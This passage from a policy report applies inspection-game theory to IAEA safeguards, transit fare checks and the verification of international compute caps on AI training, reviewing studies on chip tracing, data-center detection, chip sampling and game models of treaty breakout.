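| Verifications in the field | 3,011 | 3,136 | +4% |
| Days in the field | 13,612 | 14,302 | +5% |
| Facilities monitored remotely | 137 | 165 | +20% |

More recent totals are similar but less complete. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 facilities and locations. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 verifications and more than 2,800 commercial satellite images for 2025, up from 1,768 images in 2023.

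On average, a facility or location received 2.3 verifications in 2023, and each took 4.6 days of fieldwork. Several inspectors may share that work, so a typical visit may have been shorter. Dividing the whole budget by the number of field days gives about €13,000 a day. An extra day would probably cost much less, since the budget also pays for laboratories, cameras, satellite images and analysts in Vienna.

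There is some evidence that distance affects the schedules. The IAEA says its planners consider a facility's "geographic proximity to, and relationship with, other facilities" when they try to reduce the number of visits to it. Inspectors can also pursue several goals on one trip. Travel is probably part of the reason, but there would be reason to inspect neighboring plants together even if travel were free, because their operators can lend each other material to hide a shortage.

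The agency has regional offices in Canada and Japan, which shorten trips to two countries with large nuclear industries. Remote data transmission saves inspectors from visiting a facility just to collect readings from cameras and sensors. In 2023, remote transmission covered 12% of facilities and locations. Field days and remote monitoring both increased over the same period, so the totals don't show how many trips remote monitoring replaced.

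When the pandemic made travel difficult, some nuclear inspections happened later than planned. According to Nuclear Engineering International, inspectors spent more than 14,500 days in the field in 2021, partly on work carried over from 2020. A plant operator who expected such delays would have known that a visit was less likely.

These figures aren't enough to estimate the movement cost m because the published totals don't separate travel from work at the site. An estimate would require individual itineraries, with the time and money spent on each trip. The figures support the idea that inspectorates save on travel, but they can't show whether planning several moves ahead is worth more than the 1% to 2% that Darlington and colleagues found in their examples.

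### Violations outside the sample

The IAEA's annual conclusions depend on what its inspectors can see. In 2023, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 74 countries. For another 107, it drew that conclusion only about declared material.

The distinction matters because the best-known failures involved undeclared activities. In *Inspection games in arms control and disarmament*, Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) mention Iraq and North Korea as cases that led researchers to reconsider the system. Iraq had passed routine inspections of its declared material while running a secret weapons program, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

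From 2019 onwards, the IAEA gained access to three undeclared locations in Iran, Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, and found man-made uranium particles at each. The agency later assessed that Varamin and Turquzabad had been part of an undeclared nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s. Detection came more than a decade late, and only because traces remained and inspectors knew where to look. Inspection statistics from before 2019 would have included no violation at those places.

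Any schedule of visits, random or regular, depends on access, which inspectors can lose even at declared sites. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported in November 2026 that the IAEA had been unable to visit key Iranian facilities since the attacks of June 2025. That is about 17 months, compared with a timeliness goal of one month for highly enriched uranium. The EU noted that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material previously declared at several of these facilities.

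### Catching passengers without tickets

Fare evasion is far more common, so it offers a better chance to compare theory with data. Avenhaus applies the two-by-two game to ticket checks. A passenger gains the fare by evading, and the fine is both the passenger's penalty and the inspector's reward. If a ticket costs €2, the fine is €40 and a check costs €1, inspectors check 5% of passengers in equilibrium, and 2.5% of passengers evade. At that evasion rate, the average check brings in €1 in fines, which equals its cost.

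In Munich, the rate of checks was close to this prediction, but the city treasurer complained in 1997 that inspectors recovered only about half of their cost. Avenhaus suggests that regular evaders recognized the inspectors in time, and that the checks didn't account enough for differences between passengers. The revenue figure fits that explanation, but it would also fit if fewer people evaded than the model predicts.

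*Visible or Covert?* (Wallimann, Brütsch and Huber, 2026) examines whether uniforms affect the number of fare evaders caught per inspection hour. It uses 178,686 inspection records from 2025 from PostAuto, the largest regional bus operator in Switzerland. Inspection hours include time between vehicles as well as on board, so this is one of the few field measures that count an inspector's travel as part of the time needed for a detection.

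Wallimann and colleagues grouped the records by bus line, month, time of day and type of inspection, which gave 19,882 observations for plainclothes inspections and 1,466 for uniformed ones. Inspectors caught 0.61 evaders per hour in plain clothes and 0.41 in uniform. But the two groups worked on different kinds of lines, so the researchers used a causal forest, a machine learning method that compares the two types of inspection under similar conditions, such as local population, ownership of travel passes and recent inspection activity.

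After this adjustment, uniforms reduced detections by 0.156 per hour, or about 26% of the average of 0.6, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.21. Across five groups of observations, divided by the estimated size of the effect, the reduction ranged from 0.34 per hour to 0.03, and the smallest reduction could not be distinguished from zero. Coordinated operations, in which teams cover every exit, caught 0.072 fewer evaders per hour than ordinary inspections. They use many staff hours, including waiting time, so the lower rate does not mean that more evaders escaped.

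A fall in detections can mean that more passengers are paying. If one evader in four buys a ticket after seeing a uniform and before the inspector arrives, detections fall by a quarter and the company is better off. Inspectors checked about as many passengers per hour in uniform as in plain clothes, which fits this explanation. But some evaders may have got off the bus instead, and the records don't distinguish them from passengers who paid. Wallimann and colleagues calculated that plain-clothes inspections would catch the most evaders in 91.8% of cases, but a company that wanted the most passengers to pay might choose differently.

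Unrecorded differences, such as the skill of individual inspectors, could also affect the study's estimate because PostAuto did not assign uniforms at random. The data come from one company and include only places and times with inspections. They also don't show whether seeing a uniform makes passengers more likely to pay on later trips. The measure includes time between vehicles, but the study doesn't report that time separately or compare different routes, so it can't be used to estimate how many more evaders inspectors would catch if they traveled less.

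### A randomized patrol system

Transit police have also tried schedules from games in which the inspector leads. Wallimann and colleagues describe TRUSTS (Tactical Randomization for Urban Security in Transit Systems), which Yin and other researchers presented in 2012 and the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department tried on the city's trains. The program computes a random patrol schedule that deters fare evasion and that officers can follow. The train timetable limits officers' movements, much as a network of sites limits the patroller in the models of travel time. An officer who stops to write a fine may miss the next train on the schedule.

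To evaluate such a system, a transit company could use computed schedules on some randomly chosen days and its usual schedules on others, then compare the number of evaders caught per hour. That would measure how productive the patrols are, but it might not show whether they deter evasion, which is their main purpose. Suppose 10,000 people travel each week, 500 of them without a ticket, and inspectors check 4% of passengers at random, catching 20 evaders on average. If a new schedule halves evasion, they catch 10, but they would also catch 10 if evasion stayed the same and half of the evaders learned to avoid inspectors.

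A second team could settle the question by closing the exits of randomly chosen trains and checking everyone on board, which would give an estimate of total evasion that doesn't depend on where the patrols went. An arms control inspectorate can't do the same because it can't draw a random sample of secret facilities. It can stage tests, for example by having a separate team hide a known discrepancy at a declared site and recording how often inspectors find it. The results would apply only to the concealment methods the testers had thought of.

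## What studies of compute verification say about detection and its cost

No compute treaty exists yet, so researchers have no data center inspection records like those of the IAEA and have relied on calculations, hardware designs and a few tests on public data. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the inspectors' work into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding undeclared existing chips, and checking what declared chips are doing. They argue that the size of a violation matters most for the second task, because small hidden sites are hard to tell apart from ordinary buildings.

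### Tracing chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 plants that make the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could record each new chip at the plant and track it to a data center. In principle this works for violations of any size, though a few hundred chips are easier to lose track of than a hundred thousand.

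Existing chips are a bigger problem. Epoch AI, a research group whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI had also identified the buildings that house about 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. About 260 H100s can perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in the MIRI draft, in three months, so a million could complete almost 4,000 runs of that size in the same time.

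### Satellite images and power records

The main outward signs of a hidden data center are its cooling equipment and its power use, and both are less noticeable at smaller sites. This table is based on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis. The last column adds the compute each site could perform in 90 days with its chips running at half their peak speed.

| H100-equivalents at one site | Power draw | Outward signs | Compute in 90 days |
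|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large cooling plant, difficult to conceal | 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling plant unusual for a building of its size | 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Cooling and power use similar to a large hospital or hotel | 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them. That figure rests on a single study, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), which tested a program for recognizing data centers. The program found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could lie anywhere in that range. Intelligence agencies may be able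 to find smaller sites. However, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if it tried.

Inspectors who find a data center must also work out whether it is used for AI. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 MW. Between 10,000 and 30,000 exceed 0.1 MW, and most of those do little AI work. Power records also pick up smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, which draw a similarly large and steady load. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and consider this too little to reveal a secret site. They think searching for data centers might work above about 50,000 chips.

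Whether satellite detection is good enough depends on the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with strict limits, which range from 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI draft to 10²⁷ FLOP in two others. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days would take about 257,000 H100s, which satellites should be able to find. But in the same period, a site at the 10,000-chip limit could use 39 times the compute the MIRI draft allows. For hidden sites, the detection probability λ(a) is therefore low for small violations and rises steeply at a much larger size. The developer's best choice could then be a partial violation, even with a flat penalty.

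### Training across many sites

A large run can be split across several data centers. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each replacing a single site with 100,000. They expect some loss of efficiency, but a state could easily afford an extra cost of 30%. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues cautiously assume that the loss would be minimal, so inspectors would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones.

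The MIRI draft requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be registered. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines training across many clusters below that size. The draft already prohibited such training, but the ban would have been hard to enforce. The author simulated these networks by extrapolating from published experiments to untried scales. As a result of the study, MIRI added a second limit, which requires a cluster to be registered if its chips have more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s.

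MIRI estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many clusters. The run would need a network of tens of thousands of clusters, with technicians to set up and maintain each one. MIRI expects whistleblowers, intelligence agencies or inspections to expose the network, because evidence from one cluster could lead to the others.

If one discovery exposes the whole network, a network with more clusters is much more likely to be exposed. Suppose inspectors have the same independent chance of finding each cluster, and a 30% chance of finding at least one of 10,000. With 50,000 clusters, the chance of finding at least one rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. In the border patrol game, by contrast, catching one smuggler reveals nothing about the others.

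### Sampling chips in declared data centers

Inspectors who know where the chips are can check what the chips have been used for. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a method. At random times, software built into each chip would save a digital fingerprint of the part of the AI model in its memory. The developer would keep a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read their fingerprints and ask for the matching records. They would then repeat short segments of the training in a data center that both sides trust, to check that the records are genuine.

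One chip with a fingerprint from a prohibited run is enough to prove a violation, so a larger violation takes fewer checks to detect, as with the IAEA's sealed containers. In Shavit's main example, each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, and the inspectors want a 90% chance of detecting a run within 30 days of its end. A chip from the run then has a 95% chance of holding a fingerprint from the past month. If there are C chips and the run would occupy k of them for a year, the inspectors need to check about 2.4 × C/k chips a year.

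The first two columns of this table are from Shavit, for 10 million chips as fast as the H100. The third uses the paper's rough figure of 1,000 chips per inspector a year.

| Size of run to detect | Chips to inspect each year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 2,430,000 | 2,430 |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 299,000 | 299 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 77,200 | 77 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 6,020 | 6 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 58 | Fewer than 1 |

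The length of the run makes little difference, because a longer run needs fewer chips but gives inspectors more months to sample each one.

Shavit estimates that monitoring runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take 232 inspectors in a future with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The IAEA had about 280 inspectors in 2021. A lower cap would require many more inspectors. For 10²⁴ FLOP and Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million chips, at H100 speed, the same formula gives about 1.5 million checks a year and 1,500 inspectors.

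Shavit's method is not ready for use. Existing chips do not save such fingerprints, and researchers have already fooled early methods of checking training records. Some chips would also have to be exempt, because the software can't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modeling.

### Error near the cap

Small excesses are hard to detect even in a declared data center. Fingerprints from before a run reaches the cap are not evidence of a violation, since the developer could have stopped there. Shavit's 90% chance of detection therefore applies to runs of at least twice the cap, and he suggests that smaller violations may have limited consequences. Inspectors who consider smaller violations serious could aim for half the threshold, at twice the cost.

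Measurement adds a different kind of error. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, discusses two ways to measure the compute used in a training run. One uses the number of chips, their speed and how long they worked. The other uses the size of the model and the amount of training data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data, so a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁴ FLOP. If the two methods disagree, inspectors have a reason to investigate.

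The hardware method depends on how efficiently the chips worked, which outsiders have to estimate. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed and accurately declares 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An inspector who assumes 50% will conclude that the declared work needed only 72,000 of the 90,000 chip-days. The other 18,000 would be enough for an undeclared run of 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, although no such run took place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recognizes this risk of false alarms and suggests more precise estimates and technical help for developers whose software is inefficient.

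The parties must also agree on which compute counts toward the cap. Chips often repeat a calculation because that is quicker than retrieving the stored result, so they can perform more operations than the model needs. Developers also use compute when they generate training data with other models. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all compute that contributes directly to the final model unless the rules exclude it. Without clear definitions, two parties could honestly measure the same run near the cap and disagree about whether it exceeded the cap.

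Sampling and measurement error affect the detection of small violations differently. In the table, the sampling column uses Shavit's formula for inspectors who have a 90% chance of catching a run at twice the cap. The measurement column uses, for illustration, a standard error of 10% of the cap and an alarm at 1.2 times the cap.

| Actual compute, as a multiple of the cap | Detection by sampling chips | Alarm from measured compute |
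|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 2% (false alarm) |
| 1.1 | 21% | 16% |
| 1.2 | 37% | 50% |
| 1.3 | 50% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 68% | Nearly 100% |
| 2.0 | 90% | Nearly 100% |

If the penalty is fixed, sampling chips gives a violator reason to cheat either as much as possible or not at all, for the same reason as sampling the IAEA's containers. Measurements of compute have a margin of error, within which the risk of detection rises slowly at first, so a small excess can be the violator's best choice. An inspectorate would probably use both methods, and the balance between them would affect which violations it should expect.

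### The weakest check

Baker and colleagues break verification into four checks. Inspectors need to confirm that the developer's declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, that no undeclared work happens at known data centers, and that no hidden data centers exist. The paper describes six "layers" of evidence: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle support all four checks.

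Studies of compute verification assume that a violator will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. If the four checks detect violations with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, the overall probability of detection is therefore only 0.3. Improving the best check to 0.99 would not change this, but adding a second, independent check with a 0.3 chance of detection at the weak point would raise the overall probability to 0.51. An inspectorate should therefore spend first on its weakest check, which may well be the search for hidden sites.

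Baker and colleagues note that this rule ignores small violations that add up across several checks. For example, if two checks each miss anything below 10²⁴ FLOP, the undetected total could approach 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit. A graded cap has the same problem, because its penalty should depend on the developer's total excess, not on the part that one check finds.

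### What inspections cost

Shavit suggests that inspectors visit a data center when it holds several of the chips in the sample. Otherwise, the developer could remove the servers and ship them to a neutral site, which would also keep inspectors out of the data center. Shipping would change the scheduling problem, because the cost of checking a chip would no longer depend on where the inspectors were last.

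A higher cap lowers the total cost of travel but makes travel a larger part of each inspection. Suppose 10 million H100s are spread evenly across 500 data centers. To detect runs of 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would have to check about 50 chips at each site every month, so each trip would cover a lot of work. For runs of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, they would check only one chip per site per month, and travel could take longer than the inspection itself. For runs of 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, they would visit the average site about once in nine years.

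The next table separates the costs by when they arise. It assumes that inspectors visit the data centers in person until sensors and cameras take over the routine work.

| Cost | When it arises | Effect of remote monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Fares, lost time and moving equipment | Every switch of site | Remains only for spot checks and investigations |
| Entry checks, escorts and setting up | Every new arrival | Falls with the number of visits |
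| Inspectors' working time | Every day on site | Partly replaced by analysts' time |
| Risk to the host's secrets | Whenever inspectors or devices have access | Becomes continuous, but may be easier to limit |
| Sensors, cameras and a trusted data center | Mostly at the start, then upkeep | Rises |

The first two rows make up the movement cost m. An inspector who stays at a site avoids both costs, as a patroller who stays put does in the border game. The host also bears part of the cost of each arrival, since it has to provide escorts and protect its work. In the border game, only the patroller bears the movement cost.

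The need for secrecy could be a bigger obstacle to verification than cost. The code and weights of an advanced model may be among a government's most sensitive information, and Harack and colleagues consider the tension between transparency and security the central political problem for some agreements. The methods differ widely in how much they reveal. Scher and Thiergart say that repeating a developer's training work is potentially quite invasive, and that cameras are much less so. Baker and colleagues propose that the trusted data center report only whether the work complies, so that inspectors never see the model.

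Baker and colleagues say that inspectors might need to install a sensor for every chip to get precise measurements, or about 20 million sensors by Epoch AI's count of chips. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate. Replacing chips would cost far more. Baker and colleagues put the price of replacing just 4 million H100s at $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart estimate that on-site inspections, cameras and a chip registry could be ready within a year, but that chips that report their own location would take two to four years. Harack and colleagues think inspectors could verify rules for data centers within a few years, given purpose-built hardware and a data center that both sides have checked.

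Remote monitoring would still require some travel, because inspectors would have to check a random sample of devices for signs of tampering. Baker and colleagues also suggest that, for security reasons, inspectors could read the sensors' logs on site under the host's supervision instead of receiving them over a network. In that case, inspectors would learn more from each visit but would still have to make the trip.

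Baker and colleagues estimate that detecting violations twice as quickly costs about twice as much with most methods. They add that saving a few hours may be pointless if governments then need days to decide what to do.

### Run length and travel time

Baker and colleagues write that frontier AI development tends to take "multiple months". A trip between two data centers on different continents might take two days, including time to move equipment. Compared with a run of 90 days, that is short. But a developer with many chips can exceed a low cap much sooner, as this table shows for H100s at half their peak speed:

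| Number of chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 days | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 7.6 months |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 23 days |

Under the MIRI cap, a declared data center with 10,000 chips could break the rule in about the time it takes inspectors to arrive, and one with 100,000 chips could do so before they set out.

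Travel time also increases the number of teams an inspectorate needs. If a team spends four days at each site and two days on each trip, it can visit 15 sites in 90 days. Covering 500 sites every 90 days would take 34 teams, compared with 23 if travel took no time. On that schedule, any run of 90 days or more would overlap with a visit, while a 23-day run that started at a random time would have about a 30% chance of overlapping with one.

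Chip records would make this overlap less important. In the patrol models, the inspector usually has to arrive during the violation. With Shavit's fingerprints, the evidence remains on the chips, so inspectors can detect a run weeks after it has ended, and travel only delays detection. A two-day delay matters little if the target is to detect a run within 30 days of its end. It could matter a great deal under Plan A, because Forethought warns that a country might reach superintelligence within a week of breaking the deal. To detect a run before it finishes, inspectors would have to aim to detect it at a fraction of the threshold and sample continuously, or rely on sensors that raise an alarm immediately.

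### What extra compute buys

The advantage a developer gains by exceeding the cap shrinks as better algorithms let other developers reach the same capabilities within it. Scher and Thiergart, like the MIRI draft, use an estimate of about threefold algorithmic progress a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates about sixfold.

The gain can be expressed as a lead in time. If efficiency rises by a factor of G each year, a developer that uses x times the permitted compute is ln(x)/ln(G) years ahead of one that complies. This assumes that the cap stays fixed and that both developers have access to the same algorithms.

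| Compute used, as a multiple of the cap | Lead at threefold progress a year | Lead at sixfold progress a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.0 month | 0.6 months |
| 2 | 7.6 months | 4.6 months |
| 10 | 25 months | 15 months |
| 50 | 43 months | 26 months |

Each doubling of compute adds the same lead, so each extra unit of compute above the cap adds less than the one before. Shavit likewise notes that a model's error falls at best logarithmically as compute increases. These diminishing gains can make a partial violation the developer's best choice even under a linear penalty, unlike the proportional rewards in the border patrol game. The exception is a capability that appears only above a certain scale, since a developer that needed ten times the cap to reach it would gain little from using five times.

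Algorithmic progress also makes violations harder to detect over time. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10,000 H100s to train today would take only 1,000 in about 15 months, well below the number that satellites can reliably find. At a threefold yearly rate, the same reduction would take about 25 months. Faster progress would also make a fixed compute cap less restrictive sooner. After three years at the sixfold rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP now, which is eight times the equivalent figure at the threefold rate.

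However, a single run may not be the best use of extra compute. A developer could use the excess for many small experiments and apply the resulting algorithms in later runs that comply with the cap. A limit on individual runs would miss these experiments, but a limit on the developer's total compute could cover them.

To deter violations, an inspector needs an estimate of the violator's gain, because in the basic game the necessary visit probability is the gain divided by the penalty. Moving from the threefold to the sixfold estimate shortens the lead from any given excess by 39%. The inspector could also reduce visits by 39% if a month's lead were always worth the same, but a month is probably worth more when progress is faster, so the inspector might need as many visits or more.

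## Game models of AI agreements

Compliance with an AI agreement depends on the chance of detection, the gain from cheating, how the other side could respond, and how much monitoring both sides would pay for. Several recent game models combine some of these factors.

### The price of deterrence

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models monitoring in the most detail. In its model, a leading country and a follower agree to pause developing more capable AI, and each can comply or secretly continue. The table gives a country's payoffs before monitoring costs, which are the same for both countries.

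| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 2.5 (cooperation) | 0.6 (waiting) |
| **Advance** | 3.2 (breakout) | 1.0 (race) |

Gan calculates these payoffs from illustrative values. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth 4, which the two countries share equally unless one breaks out. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control.

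Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1.0. To avoid this, the leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower accepts, both pay for it in advance and then secretly choose whether to comply. If only one advances (a breakout), monitoring exposes it at a random time, at an average rate of μ findings a month. The other country can respond only within a window of w months. If the finding comes within that window, it restarts its own program and both get the race payoff. Otherwise, the breakout succeeds.

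The chance of a timely finding is 1 − e^(−μw). Cooperation is at least as good as a secret advance if

2.5 ≥ (1 − e^(−μw)) × 1.0 + e^(−μw) × 3.2,

which simplifies to μ ≥ ξ/w, where

ξ = ln[(breakout − race)/(cooperation − race)] = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.

With a window of 12 months, deterrence requires 0.032 findings a month, which gives monitoring a 32% chance of exposing a secret advance in time. The basic inspection game gives the same figure. A successful breakout is worth 0.7 more than cooperation, and a timely finding lowers the violator's payoff by 2.2, so the required chance of a timely finding is 0.7/2.2, or 32%.

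Countries will also reject an agreement if monitoring takes away more than they gain by cooperating. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, and Gan assumes that monitoring reduces this gain by 27μ, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27 = 0.056 findings a month. An agreement is possible only if ξ/w is at most 0.056. Even then it is not guaranteed, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too.

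At the minimum rate for deterrence, 0.032 findings a month, a country that tried a breakout anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the ceiling. The minimum rate also leaves no margin for underestimating how much the rival values a breakout. If a breakout were worth 3.7 instead of 3.2, deterrence would take 0.049 findings a month.

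### Why the agreement can expire

The response window depends on how long the follower would need to catch up with the paused leader. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up, because 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and that contribution shrinks as the gap closes.

During the pause, both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which is also the fourfold annual growth that Plan A would allow. A secret program that starts later has more compute and catches up sooner, even though the gap in capabilities has not changed. The required monitoring therefore rises:

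| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Findings needed per month | Payoff from cooperation after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The required rate reaches the ceiling at month 18.9, when the window is 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

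If monitoring costs half as much, a window of 3.45 months is enough, and cooperation remains possible until Gan's game stops applying at month 31.8. The game stops applying then because a breakout that began later would not succeed before the pause's scheduled end at month 36. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries cannot agree even at the start.

Several other inputs also change the end date. Cooperation ends at month 10.9 instead of 18.9 if a country needs two months to restart its program, or if compute doubles every three months. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement would be possible at the baseline cost. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, cooperation lasts until month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to them. By the same logic, stopping chip production would keep the window at 12 months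 and remove the expiry date.

The threat to restart must also be credible. It is credible in the example, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. But Gan's separate simulation of AI development gives an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start of the pause. At that level of risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so at first no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

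Overtaking the leader also may not be decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start of the pause overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts at month 36 and still reaches the final milestone first. The payoffs therefore rest on the assumption that a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

The model's main limitation for a graded cap is that it treats a violation as a yes-or-no choice. Findings arrive at the same rate whether the secret program is large or small, and the response is the same race. In the model, a larger program would even be safer for the violator, because it would catch up sooner. At 0.032 findings a month, a program that needed six months to catch up would face a 17% chance of timely detection, compared with 32% for one that needed 12 months. In practice, a larger program would probably be easier to find. The model also has no sites, so the cost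 of monitoring depends only on the rate of findings, not on where inspectors were last.

### What the first defector gains

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use a simpler model to ask whether an agreement would last. Their proposal is to attach a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip, which could report on the chip's work or block prohibited uses. Two powers can cooperate, which is worth 1 to each, or race. Winning the race is worth U, while losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. If d is the probability of catastrophe in a race and q is the first defector's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, neither side gains by defecting when

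U × (1 − d) × q < 1.

With U = 1.5 and d = 0.1, the agreement is stable if q is below 0.74. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 0.56. Verification helps by lowering q. If the other side discovers the defection almost immediately, the race is nearly even and q is close to 0.5, but q could be much higher if the defector builds a long lead first.

A high enough risk of catastrophe makes the agreement stable for any value of q. Aarne and Petrie give the condition as d > 1/U, but their own inequality gives d > 1 − 1/U. So for U = 1.5, the risk must exceed 33%, not 67%.

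The assumption that losing is as bad as catastrophe makes agreements look more stable than they may be, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. If losing were worth half as much as cooperation, the limit on q in the first example would fall from 0.74 to 0.61.

Aarne and Petrie use the model to compare two kinds of agreement. If chips only report violations, every country can respond immediately, which keeps q low. If chips block violations, a country that found a way around the block could race ahead while its rivals' chips were still locked. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect agreements based on reporting to be more stable, unless a violator could gain a decisive advantage within hours, which they consider implausible at present. Forethought's estimate for Plan A, a week from breaking the deal to superintelligence, is much closer to that timescale than Gan's 12 months.

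Violations are again all or nothing, although Aarne and Petrie note that real ones would range from refusing a single inspection to training a prohibited model in a secret data center. They think a more detailed model would probably not change their main conclusions.

A long relationship can make deterrence much cheaper. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) analyzes an agreement that the parties renew every period until an alarm goes off, after which they defect forever. Let G be the one-period gain from cheating, v the gain from cooperation over mutual defection, and δ the weight a country puts on the next period relative to the current one. If there are no false alarms and ψ is the chance that cheating sets off the alarm, the agreement holds when

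(1 − δ)G ≤ δψv.

With Gan's differences of G = 0.7 and v = 1.5, and with δ = 0.9, a 5% chance of detection per period is enough to deter cheating, compared with 32% in the single-period game. This assumes that undetected cheating leaves the relationship intact, which may be reasonable for a run slightly over the cap but not for a breakout that settles the contest.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a race to artificial general intelligence would be final in this way. In a nuclear standoff, a country that suffers a first strike can still retaliate, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive. The paper assumes that the first country to build a general AI it controls would dominate its rival completely. The rival could not retaliate afterward, so it would have to respond before the breakout succeeded.

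A country could also respond with sabotage instead of a race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses deterrence in which countries threaten to disable each other's dangerous AI projects through covert sabotage, cyberattacks or military strikes. It warns that if projects became resistant to sabotage and cyberattacks, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. An inspecting country's options for responding could therefore get worse over time, even if its ability to detect violations did not.

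### When transparency is a threat

In Gan's model, more monitoring costs money but does no other harm. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring can also threaten the monitored state's security, and that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to assure others that it is complying, but not so much that it makes the state insecure. If no level of monitoring does both, the states won't reach an agreement, even when both would save money by disarming. Their online appendix shows that the main results also hold when both sides may arm, as both would in an AI race.

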